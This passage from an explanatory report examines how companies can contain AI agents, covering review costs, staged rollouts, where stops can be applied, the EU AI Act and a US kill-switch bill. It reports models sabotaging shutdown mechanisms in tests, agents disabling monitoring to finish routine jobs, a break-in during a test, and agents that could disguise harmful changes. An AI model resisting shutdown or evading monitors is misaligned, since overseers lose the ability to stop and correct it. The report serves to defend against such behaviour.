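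But it depends on someone reviewing the proposals. If the fleet makes 1,000 changes a week and each takes an engineer half an hour to review, the company needs about 13 engineers just for reviews, which costs $2.6 million a year at $100 an hour. Many companies would cut the reviews short or have the agents do them.

A cheaper arrangement is to sort changes by what they affect. Two engineers each spend an hour reviewing any change to permissions, logging, monitors, the release process or another agent's harness. If these are 5 per cent of all changes, the reviews take 100 hours a week. The other changes go through automatic tests and review by a model from a different developer, and engineers read a random 5 per cent of them, which takes another 24 hours a week. The total is about three engineers and $645,000 a year. A fixed rule must sort the changes by which files they affect, because an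 agent could describe a dangerous change as harmless.

An agent could still hide something harmful in an ordinary file. The company can limit the damage by running new code on 1 per cent of its servers for an hour before releasing it to the rest. This delays every release by an hour and catches code that breaks something immediately, but not code written to act later. The servers also need narrow permissions, so that code on the public website cannot reach the payment gate.

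Stopping the fleet by mistake would also be expensive. If it does the work of 50 engineers who each cost $800 a day, pausing all of it for a day loses $40,000 of work. That is a good reason to divide the fleet into groups with separate credentials, so the company can pause one group without the others. If the company suspects the model itself, though, that suspicion would still apply to every group.

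### Does containment or basic security come first?

People who advise companies disagree about how much of this spending makes sense. Some think containment should never depend on trust in the model. Others think ordinary faults and outside attackers cause most losses, so a company should deal with those before it worries about scheming.

Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* takes the first view. It criticises guidance on agents from the University of California, Berkeley, which recommends emergency shutdowns while citing tests in which models sabotaged their shutdown mechanism 79 times out of 100. According to the article, an agent can do this without bad intent, simply because being shut down would stop it from finishing its task. The article therefore recommends that people approve sensitive actions in advance and that software check the agent's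 planned actions against its permissions. It also recommends limits on the agent's speed and spending, and a stop mechanism that also halts any sub-agents.

The argument fits the October incidents, in which OpenAI's agents disabled monitoring while trying to finish routine jobs. But shutdown tests cannot measure how often an agent would resist in everyday work. The article's requirement for approval before sensitive actions also depends on reviewers paying attention. Anthropic's trial suggests that people stop doing so after a few dozen requests, so approval can protect a company only if the company keeps the list of sensitive actions short.

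The best-known case for the other view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which people gradually adopted and learned to control. They regard catastrophe from misaligned AI as a speculative risk, and they treat deception by models as an important engineering problem that developers can test for and fix. They also expect people to trust an AI system with consequential decisions only after it has proved reliable in less critical work.

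Security practitioners who spoke to IT Brew give similar advice without the theory. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security says existing defences still work against attacks that use AI, but have to cope with the attacks' greater speed. Brian Trzupek of DigiCert recommends listing all the company's agents, dividing them into small groups and giving each an identity whose access the company can revoke. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular wants credentials that expire, so agents "don't operate in perpetuity".

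Known incidents support this order of priorities. Of the 1,213 incidents Perez analysed, only two involved a system resisting a stop. In one, a robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In the other, the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political theme into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither looks much like scheming. However, only about a tenth of the incidents involved agents, and a model that hid its conduct well would not be in the database. The figures show that a company is far more likely to meet an ordinary failure, but they are weak evidence about the danger from capable agents with broad access.

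Much of the disagreement is about whether an agent's good behaviour in minor work is evidence of how it will behave in major work. Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation is reasonable for faults, which appear in minor work too. It is much weaker for a model that can tell when the stakes are low, so a company should keep auditing an agent's large payments even after a year of small payments without problems.

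The positions have moved closer in some respects. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with several forecasters who expect much faster and more dangerous progress. They agreed that alignment remains unsolved and that AI systems should not make important decisions or control critical systems.

The two sides also recommend many of the same controls. Narayanan and Kapoor list monitoring, audits, circuit breakers and the principle of least privilege, which means giving each user or program only the access its job requires. Everything the practitioners recommended to IT Brew would also suit someone who distrusts the model.

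A company that worries only about faults and outsiders can let a copy of the model check the agent's work, send auditors where past errors occurred, and restart the agent after a clean test. If it also distrusts the model, it needs a different checker, audits where the possible damage is greatest, and limits that stay in place after the restart. For most companies, basic security should come first, since it costs little and provides much of the containment. The extra precautions are worthwhile for the coding fleet and the invoice agent's largest payments, but not for the support drafts.

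### What the developer and the customer can each do

A company cannot implement all of these safeguards alone. Perez points out that companies using AI cannot inspect the model and have to rely on the developer's account of it. An airline does not build its aircraft either, but it employs engineers, collects its own flight data and can count on independent accident investigators. Perez finds no such independent check for companies that use AI.

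Only the developer can look inside the model, change its training or test it before release. The customer chooses the agent's task and decides what it may access. If the customer runs the harness, OpenAI holds the customer responsible for credentials, access controls and the surrounding systems. If the developer runs it, the developer must isolate customers from one another and protect any credentials it stores, but the customer still decides how much access to grant. OpenAI also says that whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for the outcome. This position benefits OpenAI, which sells models, but the advice is sound because only the customer knows which payments or records matter most.

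The power to stop an agent is divided too. Perez identifies six places where someone could intervene:

| Place to intervene | Who usually controls it | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Developer | Instructions the model has already issued |
| The agent's access to tools | Customer | Attempts by another route |
| The server that runs the harness | Customer or cloud company | A new copy started elsewhere |
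| The servers that run the model | Developer | The harness and its unfinished tool calls |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Systems already running, since export controls cover only buying chips |
| The electricity supply | Utility or data centre | Effects outside the machine, while its logs may be lost |

The customer can stop its own invoice agent without the developer's help, as long as it controls the agent's tools. It cannot stop the same model from running at other companies or prevent the developer from withdrawing it. Before signing a contract, the customer should ask for the results of deception tests on the exact version it will use, notice before that version changes, a contact who can stop the service at night, and a promise to preserve records after an incident.

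Gartner's *First Take* advises companies to route their agents' requests through a proxy, an intermediate program they control, so that they can switch to another developer's model if the first becomes unavailable. A company whose software is hard-coded to use one developer's service would have no quick way to switch. Gartner adds that a company's clients, and perhaps its insurer, will increasingly ask whether it can stop its agents if the developer fails to.

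### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for stopping along similar lines, though only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to give human overseers a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. The Act does not define a safe state. Perez also notes that no public authority has the power to press the button.

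Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation using a system, to suspend it if it may present a risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must also monitor the system using the provider's instructions, and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities of such a risk without undue delay. Perez objects that the provider writes those instructions, and that the Act gives the deployer no independent way to find risks they omit.

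Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, amended the Act after delays to the technical standards and to the national bodies that will check compliance. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products.

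An agent that ranks job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but one that pays suppliers probably would not. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, takes on the provider's duties. It could then have to give its users a working way to stop a model that another firm trained and still runs.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is still only a bill in the U.S. Congress. It would require covered companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users, suspend an account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. It would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop and earned their provider at least $500 million in the previous year. A firm that only uses an invoice agent would not be covered.

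Such a firm could still lose access to its model. After certain incidents, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and the developer would have to warn its users only as far as practicable. The developer could appeal to the Secretary, but the order would stay in force during the appeal, which could take up to five days to decide. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, its sponsor, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, after which he would have to introduce it again. PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, lists at least ten more cosponsors since September, from both parties, but no votes. IT Brew mentions a Senate proposal for an "emergency button", announced in September.

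Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stopping requirements in only seven: two each from China and South Korea, and one each from the EU, California and Vietnam. Only three of the seven provide for stopping a system in operation. Most of the others apply to a service or its use. California, for example, requires a developer to revoke the licence of a customer that removes the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated. None of the forty provides for a stop at several places at once, although an agent with sub-agents and queued work may need one.

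Some of these texts do cover systems that resist control. An explanatory passage in the EU's AI Act says high-risk systems should have built-in constraints that they cannot override. The EU's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models lists deception and losing the ability to shut a model down among the risks developers should assess. Laws in California and New York require developers to report certain cases in which a model deceives them to get around their monitoring, but don't give anyone the power to stop the model.

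The US bill is the most explicit. Under it, an incident could be interference with a lawful shutdown order, or a system hiding its actions or intentions from a monitor. The developer would also have to confirm that it had carried out an order, and the government would have to verify this through an audit or inspection. But the bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the Hugging Face break-in began in a test of an unreleased model.

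The bill makes a model's resistance a reason to order a shutdown, but it would not expressly require a developer to show beforehand that its shutdown works on a model that resists. Perez's account of the seven binding instruments includes no requirement that a company test this either.
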